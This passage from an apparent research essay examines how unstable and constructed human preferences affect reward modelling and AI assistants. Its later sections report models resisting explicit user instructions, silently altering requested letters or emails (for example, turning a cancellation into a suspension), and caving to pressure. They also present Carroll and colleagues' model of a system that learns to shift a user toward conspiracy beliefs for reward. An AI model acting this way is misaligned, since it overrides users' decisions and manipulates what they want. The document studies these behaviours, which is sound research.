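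Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. Those who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse it again, whereas people who had changed their minds for good would be expected to keep their new judgment. Random departures from a settled view would produce this result. For example, someone who leans towards "should" might give that answer 92 per cent of the time. Their third answer would then differ from their second half the time if their first two answers differed, but only about 9 per cent of the time if the first two agreed.

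Some people may have reversed their choices after reflection. About 19 per cent of the reversals between the first two rounds came from people who said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind. A system that treated every reversal as noise would discard these changes too.

### Bets that people choose one way and price the other

Random departures should be about as common in one direction as in the other when people are evenly divided. In *preference reversal*, the inconsistencies mostly run one way. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

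| Bet | Outcomes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4, 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16, 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Participants first chose whether they would rather play a safe bet or a long shot. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone might choose the safe bet but ask $4 for it and $6 for the long shot, which reverses the ranking implied by their choice.

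Of 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. Over all the pairs, students priced the long shot higher in 83 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet, but priced the safe bet higher in only 6 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the long shot. The students weren't indifferent between the bets, as most of them never described a preference as slight.

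In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money and had three chances to consider each decision. They chose the safe bet 57 per cent of the time but gave it the higher price only 30 per cent of the time. Mistakes can't turn a majority for one bet into a majority for the other if they are rarer than correct answers and equally likely whichever bet a person prefers, so the method of asking must have affected the answers.

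Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People who choose have no such starting point, so the odds matter more. In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also concluded that people give payoffs more weight when pricing than when choosing, and found a similar reversal for payments at different times.

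The effect has persisted despite many attempts to remove it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), set out to show that it came from poor experimental method, but it remained when they added real incentives and other controls. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found it among customers of a Las Vegas casino. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reported reversals in paid online experiments in which 151 people valued lotteries and 152 valued delayed payments.

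The cause of preference reversals is less certain than their existence. If people misprice bets because it is hard to compare a bet with a sum of money, making the comparison easier should reduce reversals, but *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* reports that it did not.

*Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, showed in six studies with 719 participants that the way of asking can also change which of two actions people judge more moral.

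Value learning therefore needs to model choices and prices separately. Suppose a travel assistant learns from the trips Ana picks and from the most she says she would pay for each. If it uses both to estimate a single score for each trip, the two will partly cancel out, and she will look indifferent between a reliable cheap trip and a risky spectacular one. A model that gives payoffs more weight in pricing could predict both kinds of answer. It still wouldn't show which ranking to act on, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that either could be the preference and the other the bias.

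### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) suggested that people may have no settled price to report. They asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and to say whether they would buy various products for that amount. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

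Nearly all of the students nevertheless offered more for the keyboard than for a computer trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. An irrelevant number influences the first valuation, and later valuations are sensible relative to the first. In other experiments, they paid people to listen to unpleasant noises. People who had first considered a high price kept asking for more than others did, but everyone asked for more money for longer noises.

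Replications have found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found that arbitrary numbers had very little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated one of the noise experiments and found a much smaller effect than the original had. The claim that irrelevant numbers can shift valuations is fairly safe, but a threefold difference in price is not a good guide to how large the shift usually is.

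Even a small effect weakens the argument that consistent choices are evidence of fixed preferences. If Ana's first lunch in a new town happens to cost 14 euros, she may come to regard that price as normal and order consistently for years. Her record would fit a fixed reward function very well, but a cheaper first lunch might have led to a different and equally consistent record. A system could trust her orders more as evidence of her taste in soup and sandwiches than of how much she wants to spend.

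Psychologists such as Slovic developed these findings into the theory of *constructed preferences*. A person forms a constructed preference while answering a question or making a choice, instead of recalling a view they already held. For example, people know that they like winning money and dislike risk, but they may never have decided how much risk they would accept for a larger prize. They decide when they are asked, and the form of the question affects which consideration comes to mind first.

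The theory fits hard trade-offs much better than easy ones. When one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, participants' answers in the kidney studies were 99 per cent stable, so they were not constructing a new answer each time. A reasonable version of the theory is that people have firm views about what counts in an option's favour, but much looser views about how to weigh one advantage against another.

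### Varying an answer on purpose

People may also change their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries, and paid each of them for one randomly selected round. When the repetitions were far apart, 90 per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. The experimenters then asked questions three times in a row, after telling the students they would, and 71 per cent still gave different answers to the same question.

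Nearly all the variation occurred on questions with no obvious best answer. In one of these, the first lottery paid 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens with equal probability and the second paid 19, 32, 38 or 86, so both had the same average. When asked afterwards, most students said they had varied their answers deliberately, often to spread their risk. In some rounds they could also pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29 per cent did so at least once.

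Mixing between two options can make sense for someone with two competing concerns. Suppose option A scores 8 for safety and 2 for excitement, and option B scores 2 for safety and 8 for excitement. A person who judges each option by its worse score gives both a 2. A coin toss between A and B averages 5 on each concern, so this person would prefer the toss to choosing either option.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, reply that ordinary inconsistency mostly has a simpler cause, which is that people are nearly indifferent between the options. They point out that the lotteries in the "hard" questions had average payoffs within about 7 tokens of each other, while those in the "easy" questions differed by at least 15. The students may have varied their answers to the hard questions for this reason, as the noisy-choice formula predicts.

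They tested this with 103 students, who made 37 choices four times each, with the repetitions spread out. The students then saw every pair again and could ask for a mixture, such as a three-in-four chance of the first lottery. If they had been mixing on purpose, their earlier choices should have been in similar proportions. Students asked for a mixture in 945 cases, but their earlier choices matched it in only 15 per cent of these. If they had mentally tossed a suitably weighted coin each time, about 41 per cent of cases would have matched. In 61 per cent of cases, the student had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times.

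Both results can be right. People often like to mix options when they know a choice will recur or when someone offers them a mixture, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept this. When the repetitions are far apart and unannounced, being nearly indifferent better explains why people change their choices. Ana's lunch resembles the first case, because she knows she will eat again tomorrow and may want variety for its own sake. An annotator who unknowingly sees the same pair of AI answers twice is closer to the second.

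### Whether experience reveals a settled preference

Most of these experiments put people in unfamiliar situations, and some economists doubt that the results apply to everyday choices. Charles Plott, who had helped to confirm preference reversal, proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in 1996. On this view, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them. Their choices are impulsive and inconsistent at first, then come closer to what they wanted all along.

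John List (2003) found evidence that sports memorabilia traders with more experience are less inclined to keep an item just because they were given it. He gave each person one of two collectables of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should accept, because about half will have received the one they like less. About 45 per cent of professional dealers swapped. Among ordinary visitors to the show, frequent traders swapped at about the same rate, but only about 7 per cent of the less experienced visitors did.

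People who are less attached to their possessions might simply be more likely to become traders, so List returned to some of the same people about a year later. Those who had traded more in the meantime had become more willing to swap. Preference reversal also responds to experience. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied it with repetition, feedback and markets. In some of their markets, the one-sided pattern disappeared after a few rounds.

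Agranov and Ortoleva argue that this kind of discovery does not explain their data, because most students were still varying their answers late in the experiment. But the students learned nothing about their winnings until the end, so they had little chance to find out what they liked. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis that people learn their preferences from feedback.

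Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people in repeated experimental markets tended to move their bids towards the previous round's price. People who do this become more consistent, but they may be picking up a value from the market instead of discovering their own. An experimenter can test this by exposing similar groups to different market prices. If the groups settle on different values, experience has shaped their preferences.

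The hypothesis is most plausible where people choose often and soon learn whether they like the result. Ana knows within minutes whether she enjoyed the soup, so an assistant could reasonably give less weight to her first few orders at a new café. Someone who allocates a kidney in a hypothetical case sees no outcome, and even a surgeon cannot see what would have happened to the other patient. People learn little from repetition alone in such cases, so an assistant has no good reason to expect their answers to settle on a view they held from the start.

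### Which exceptions a repeated choice can identify

As in the four offices, the order of the answers matters as well as the totals. Suppose most people answer A to a question, and an experimenter asks five people that question ten times each.

| Answers in order | Most likely explanation | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A A B A A A A | Lapse | 90% |
| B B B B B B B B B B | Exceptional person | 100% |
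| A A A A A B B B B B | Lasting change | 50% |
| A B A B A B A B A B, with B in every evening session | Exceptional situation | 50% |
| A B B A B A A A B B | No settled preference, or deliberate mixing | 50% |

The stability score identifies the lapse and the exceptional person but is the same for the last three people. The order of their answers distinguishes them fairly well. Someone who answers at random can also give five As followed by five Bs, but only 2 of the 252 possible orders of five As and five Bs contain a single switch.

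Repeating a question works best for identifying exceptional people, because ten consistent answers are very unlikely to be ten mistakes. It identifies exceptional situations only if the experimenter varies or records the relevant circumstance, such as the time of day. If nobody recorded it, asking the question twice in each session, as in the larger kidney studies, gives a partial check. If a person's answers agree more often on the same day than on different days, something longer-lasting than a moment, such as a mood or a change of mind, is affecting them.

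Two weeks is too short to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. Someone who switches to B on day six and stays there until day fourteen may have changed for good or may be having a bad week. The answers in the table's last row look the same whether the person is indifferent, has never formed a view or enjoys variety. An experimenter can learn more by offering a mixture, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did, or by showing the person their conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by.

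## Human feedback and AI assistants in use

Annotators who help train chat assistants rarely judge the same pair of answers twice. Repeating a judgment costs as much as judging a new pair, and the usual training procedure doesn't use information about who gave each judgment. Researchers therefore can't use most training datasets to measure how stable annotators' judgments are. They have had to look for near-repeats in existing data or run small experiments.

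### Ratings of similar items

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar requests, and called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

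By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted. A wider search found 43,933 similar pairs, of which 55 per cent were inconsistent, close to the 56 per cent that Ghafouri and colleagues report for the median PRISM annotator.

These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves, because the search in PRISM matched requests rather than the answers people were scoring. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical requests, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other pairs, the annotator may have liked one answer better. The same problem probably inflates the 55 per cent, because PRISM participants opened each conversation by scoring several models' answers to the same message.

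PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs, one request was more harmful than the other. In one pair, for example, the first request asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details the school keeps. In 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies, annotators gave a clearly higher score to the request that the researchers also considered more harmful.

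The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, are a better test. In 71 per cent of 281 comparisons, the scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17 per cent they were more than 30 points apart. As in the kidney studies, people were most consistent when the answer was obvious. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 5 per cent of comparisons for a harmless pair about Goldman Sachs executives, 22 per cent for a pair about reverse-engineering software, and 24 per cent for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

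Even these pairs may not have seemed equivalent to the people who rated them. The two reactor requests received average scores of 80 and 65, so annotators as a group saw some difference. One wording mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output and could sound more like an engineering question. The average scores for the software pair differed by only one point, so the large individual differences there look more like noise. Similar items can replace repeated ones only if annotators would see no relevant difference between them, and here one researcher decided that on the annotators' behalf.

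Ghafouri and colleagues also found 44 cases in PRISM where a person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello". The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They relied largely on the content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so the classification is an interpretation. The person may also have scored the greeting against other answers on the screen, which would be a hidden context. Because the researchers looked only at repeats with different scores, the 44 cases don't show how often people gave the same score twice.

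### Why removing annotators changes the labels

The most striking result in the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. This result does not rest on repeated items, or even on similar pairs. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated

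$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that someone's scores within a theme are about as spread out as scores picked at random from everything they rated. The researchers took this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Suppose Chloe scores all five self-harm requests at 100 and all five privacy requests at 0. Her ratio is 0. Dev scores the five requests in each theme at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, because some are much worse than others. His ratio is about 1, which counts as no better than random on this measure. Yet each of them might repeat their own scores if asked again. The ratio partly measures whether people distinguish between mild and serious requests on the same theme, which a developer would want them to do.

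Annotators with ratios below the median gave scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. The scale may explain some of this difference, since people who score almost every serious request near 100 have little room to vary within a theme. Keeping only the low-ratio half still leaves a stricter group, which can change a panel's usual verdict. If 45 per cent of all annotators score a request above 50, a panel of five will have a majority for "harmful" about 41 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of the stricter half do so, the figure is 68 per cent.

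In simulations with panels of five, using only the low-ratio half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the high-ratio half changed it on 11. The labels depend on who does the rating, which is a good reason to worry about small panels but doesn't show that the low-ratio half is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

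### The same comparison three days later

Having the same people judge the same comparisons again avoids these problems. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that used stored information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten people judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

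They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. If every comparison were equally close and each judgment independent, this would mean people chose their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. On the controversial kidney pairs, the corresponding figure was between 86 and 88 per cent.

Agreement was 74 per cent where people had first called one answer "much better" and 59 per cent where they had called it "slightly better". The noisy-choice formula predicts a gap in this direction, but with so few comparisons, chance could produce one this large. The overall figure is uncertain by at least 11 percentage points either way, and by more if the ten people differed in consistency. People could also answer "about the same", which would count as disagreement even if their view had moved only slightly. The result is rough evidence that annotators'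 judgments of two fluent answers are far from random but also far from fixed.

The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on "much better" judgments, where it predicted the preferred answer 73 per cent of the time. If people agree with themselves in 74 per cent of such cases, a model that always predicted each person's usual favourite would be right about 85 per cent of the time, so no such model could avoid every error.

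### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

In choice blindness experiments, someone makes a choice, the experimenter secretly replaces it with the rejected option, and the person often defends the replacement. Petter Johansson and colleagues first showed this in 2005 with photographs of faces. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested it with fifty online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the comparisons, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the worker to explain the choice. Four times per worker, it was the answer they had rejected.

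The workers failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers reported none. One worker had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. After the swap, the worker saw the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

Noticing a swap depends mainly on memory, so missing one does not show that these workers had no preference. A worker has to remember which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they picked while seeing only one of them. Someone can forget that and still pick the same paragraph if they see the pair again. The explanations also suggest that some workers retained a trace of their original choice. In 69 of the 200 cases, the worker gave reasons that fitted the paragraph they had originally chosen, although they were looking at the other one. In 42 cases, the reasons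 fitted the replacement. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match to either.

Some workers probably noticed the swaps without reporting them. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had reported none of their four swaps described the manipulation. Wu replies that silent noticing makes no practical difference, because annotation platforms collect only labels. But real platforms record the worker's original choice and do not swap it, so the experiment does not show that 91 per cent of labels, or any other share, are wrong.

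Earlier studies cited by Wu provide better evidence that choice blindness can change what people want. People were more inclined to choose a face later if they had defended it after not choosing it, and they shifted their voting intentions after an experimenter reversed their political answers. This suggests that the original preferences were weak enough for a false report to alter them. Wu's workers may have had weak preferences too, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time. To find out, an experimenter would have to show them the same pairs again without a swap, which Wu lists as future work.

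### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much damage wrong labels cause, by deliberately reversing some of the 160,800 comparisons in a public training set and training reward models on the result. Reversed labels weaken the fitted preference just as Ana's unrecorded situations did. If the better of two answers wins with probability $p$ and someone reverses a random share $s$ of the labels, it then wins with probability

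$$q = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With enough data, the better answer still gets the higher score as long as $s$ is below one half. The table shows this for an answer that wins 80 per cent of comparisons, along with the accuracy loss Wu measured in the smaller of two reward models. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher.

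| Labels reversed | Comparisons won by the better answer | Fitted score difference | Accuracy lost in Wu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | None |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

The average score difference halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33 per cent for the larger one, compared with 22 per cent in the calculation. A developer who checked only accuracy would have noticed little at any of these levels.

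When score differences are smaller, random errors in the fitted scores can more easily outweigh a small real difference. The smaller differences are otherwise harmless, because the scale is only a convention. A model trained with 10 per cent of labels reversed ranked 11 per cent of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Its accuracy was only 0.9 percentage points lower, because about 6 per cent of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5 per cent went from wrong to right.

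Wu then had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and judged the chosen answers with the model trained on the original labels. The more labels were wrong, the less this selection helped. The model trained with half the labels reversed did no better than picking at random, as it must, because such labels contain no information. Yet its own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so the problem could not be detected from those scores.

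Reversing the labels on the closest 30 per cent of pairs did the most damage and nearly eliminated the score differences, while reversing the clearest 30 per cent left them largely intact. This could be a concern because annotators waver most on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas an annotator with no view at all would get about half of them wrong.

Ordinary lapses are less of a problem than these results suggest, because the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for them. But a lasting change in preferences can look like random error. If a fifth of annotators come to dislike a style of answer that everyone used to favour, the labels look the same as if 20 per cent of them had been reversed at random. Accuracy would hardly fall, and the reward model would still favour the style, but less strongly.

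Replacing human judges with language models doesn't remove the problem of unstable preferences. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. Some of the nine seem to have relied on their own written reasons to reject the false claim. When DeepSeek-R1 had given its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91 per cent of the time.

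Most of these models are now old, and such findings go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou repeated 50 widely cited tests of language models on 20 models released up to September 2026 (*The shelf life of LLM findings*, 2026). The original effect had largely disappeared in 22 cases, including models' tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged.

### Changes that assistants miss

An assistant may record each user's preferences and consult that record in later conversations. Suppose Ana told her assistant in January that she loves ramen, and in March that her doctor wants her to eat less salt. If the assistant recommends ramen in April, it may have failed to infer that her preference had changed, or it may have inferred the change and failed to act on it. Asking the assistant what Ana wants now would help show which happened.

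*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models can track changes in preferences that the user never states outright. Each model reads about six months of conversation, in which events in a user's life imply new preferences, and then picks the most suitable of five replies. The best of 25 models was right 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The newest models tested included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so current ones may do better. The score does not distinguish between failing to work out the new preference and working it out but still picking a reply that suits the old one.

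When a user states a change explicitly, a model does not need to infer it. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models texts in which a variable, such as a meal preference, changed several times, and asked for its latest value. In 331 of its 333 errors, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave an earlier value of the same variable. It made almost no mistakes on texts of the same length without changes, so length alone did not cause the errors.

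Larger models can handle many more changes. GPT-4o usually failed after 256 changes, but GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 questions at that length correctly. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had trouble only with much harder material, such as warehouse logs in which 2,048 operations moved parcels between slots. Asked what a slot currently held, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although both got all 40 right when given the final state directly. Strong models will therefore probably follow "I've gone off soup, I want sandwiches now", but may not always follow a long chain of changes that depend on one another.

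Guo and colleagues also examined two of the smaller models with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity. When the model had answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 85 per cent in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama. These figures fell to between 3 and 6 per cent when the team shuffled the labels as a check. The models still held the current value but failed to act on the change.

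The likely cause is the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each earlier part of the text affects the next word. It converts scores into weights with the same exponential formula as the noisy-choice model. If the current value scores 1 unit higher than each of four old values, it gets a weight of $e/(e+4)$, or about 40 per cent, and the old values together get 60 per cent. A user who has changed their mind often is therefore harder to serve, even if each change was clear.

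Qwen also answered with an old value between 76 and 95 per cent of the time when the old value was mentioned again shortly before the question. Some of these mentions could be read as a return to the old preference, but Qwen still gave an old value 26 per cent of the time when the text clearly marked the mention as being about the past. If someone says "I used to have soup every day" just before asking for lunch, such a model could choose soup.

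### Preferences that are valid but don't apply

Assistants also have to recognise when a situation is an exception to a user's stored preference. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same user request, but the preference suits only one of them. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation they can afford hand-poured coffee, and in the other they have only enough credit for coffee from an urn.

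The models first chose from four ready-made replies, and handled both situations correctly in 24 to 66 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. When they wrote their own answers, this fell to between 4 and 18 per cent, and they used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs. The two tasks are scored differently, so the success rates are not directly comparable. But even in the pairs where the models had chosen both replies correctly, they overused the preference in 72 to 92 per cent when writing their own answers.

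In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the right replies, but when it wrote its own answer for the user with little credit, it advised skipping the urn and getting coffee at another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, although a person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with the advice. Two people who checked a sample of 200 pairs agreed almost perfectly on when a preference applied, so most cases are probably clearer than this one. The scoring also left out answers that offered one option for each situation, such as "choose X if you're alone, but Y if you have company", although some users would find those helpful.

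Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, investigated where the process fails. They asked several smaller models whether each stored preference should affect the answer, and separately asked them to write the answer. In one set of tests, Gemma-4-31B rejected 99 per cent of the preferences that didn't apply, but a judging model scored its written answers 9.4 out of 10 for how closely they followed those same preferences.

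Jang and colleagues then asked models to do both tasks together, first deciding whether each preference applied and then writing the answer. Models mostly followed their own decisions, but the decisions got worse. Ministral-3-8B, a small model, correctly rejected 84 per cent of inapplicable preferences when it only had to decide, but 19 per cent when it also had to write an answer. Just mentioning in the prompt that an answer would follow made the models more likely to use a preference, although they could still distinguish between preferences that applied and those that didn't. For these models, a correct decision about whether a preference applies is poor evidence that the next answer will respect that decision.

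A stored preference can also affect answers to questions it was not about. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes how assistants with a stored note about the user responded to requests for help with a choice that depended on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. When the note was unrelated, the assistants almost always set out the trade-off. When it said the user liked short answers, they simply picked an option in 3 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

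People don't always like an assistant to use what it knows about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own questions. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used their stored information 39 per cent of the time and the one that ignored it 42 per cent of the time. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal information wherever possible, the figures were 35 and 49 per cent. The researchers chose questions where the stored information made a large difference, so the results may not apply to everyday use. Automatic judges favoured the personalised answers considerably more often than the users did, so developers who rely on such judges may be encouraging a habit that users dislike.

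### Past conversations that override an instruction

An assistant can also receive a clear request and still give more weight to what the user said before. Yang (2026, *When History Overrides Intent*) tested this with six models. In each run, a model spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex. In some runs the executive defended the decision, firmly or with doubts, and then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others the executive came to regret the decision and then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return.

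GPT-5.5 wrote the requested text in all 45 of its runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. Without the preceding conversation, the five models that Yang could still test wrote all 130 requested texts. The conversation therefore caused the resistance, but it's less clear why. No version of the conversation supported the final request, so the models may have objected to the change of direction or to a decision that looked unwise once they knew the details.

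Some of this resistance is also defensible. In 49 of the 73 cases where a model held back the text, it questioned the decision or asked what had changed instead of refusing outright. The executive had given no reason for a major reversal, and a good human assistant might have asked too.

Changing the text without saying so is harder to defend. Of the 197 texts the models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had requested. DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote 44 of the 45 texts requested of it but altered 29, mostly by adding apologies or conciliatory language. In a second scenario, a founder discussed a stock-market listing with the model, decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did what the founder asked. Another 45 contained no email, and 36 contained one saying the listing was only paused or delayed.

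Yang then studied what people do with such a text. In an online experiment, 360 people played investors who had promised money to a start-up and, with an AI assistant's help, written a letter recommending it. After another investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and the script differed between six groups of about 60 people.

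| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned or opposed the decision first (three groups) | 47% to 60% | 0% | 40% to 53% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 12% | 75% | 13% |

People in the last group were about as likely to send a letter as those whose assistant had obeyed, but most of them sent one that did something other than what they had asked for. They also didn't feel that the assistant had interfered, rating how far it had questioned their decision at 2.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.5 in the group whose assistant had obeyed. Open objections stopped many people from sending a letter, but everyone in those groups who did send one sent the letter they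 had asked for.

Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension and 11 said they wanted to cancel. Yang asked only after the letters had gone, so it isn't clear who had noticed the difference, who had changed their mind and who had adopted the letter's position after sending it. The same difficulty arises with Wu's annotators, who explained choices they had not made. Yang's participants also had nothing real at stake and couldn't edit the letter themselves, though they could ask for changes. More of them would probably have read it carefully if their own money had been involved.

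People were not very firm about cancelling either. When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter as instructed, 43 per cent said afterwards that they would rather suspend, compared with 70 per cent when it substituted another letter. Part of the shift therefore happened without any pressure from the assistant, perhaps because people remembered the case they had made for investing. Yang excluded 125 people who took part during a technical problem, but including them hardly changes the results.

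An assistant that learned from the letters people sent would record 45 decisions to suspend, even though nobody had asked for a suspension and 11 of those people still said they wanted to cancel.

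## Preferences that the AI system changes, and which ones should count

In Yang's experiment, the assistant's letter had helped produce the recorded decisions, so better records would not have solved the problem. If an AI system can change what people want, someone has to decide which of their wants it should serve, even if it infers all of them correctly.

### A reward function that the AI system can alter

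Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this situation. A standard reinforcement learning problem has one reward function, which stays fixed. In their model, the person is in a "cognitive state" $\theta_t$ at each step $t$, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action $a_t$ influences both the next state of the world and the next cognitive state:

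$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In the fitting procedure that pooled Ana's lunches, $\theta$ had no time label. Here it has one, and the system can move it.

Their main example concerns Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his ordinary state. The two Bobs evaluate these actions very differently:

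| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because ordinary Bob is still the one judging it. Every later one gains 100. Over $H$ steps, converting Bob and keeping him converted yields

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

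while leaving him alone yields $10H$. Over two steps, leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0. Over three, converting him wins by 100 to 30, and over ten by 800 to 100. Ordinary Bob would have scored those ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000.

The system can learn to convert people without being programmed to, because Bob's reactions are part of its environment and training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward there. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a system can make a single, permanent change to a person. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, maximising felt satisfaction favours the change over any long enough period, because the initial loss of reward is spread over more steps as the period grows.

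Making the system plan less far ahead helps with only some kinds of influence. A system that plans only two steps ahead does not influence Bob. But clickbait pleases people immediately and disillusions them later, so a system that plans one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube experimented with longer planning partly for this reason.

The arithmetic in Bob's case also assumes that the two Bobs' rewards are on the same scale. Choices alone can't establish this, because the zero point of each scale is only a convention. If we subtract 200 from both of converted Bob's rewards, they become −300 and −100. He makes the same choices as before, but converting him now scores −100 at every step and is never worthwhile.

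An engineer could instead ask each Bob to rate conspiracy theories with a number. But ordinary Bob could then protect himself by answering −10,000, and converted Bob could respond with an even larger positive number. Carroll and colleagues discuss such strategic answers and accept that comparisons between one person's different selves are disputed. Their example proves that the incentive can exist, but doesn't show how strong it is in any real product.

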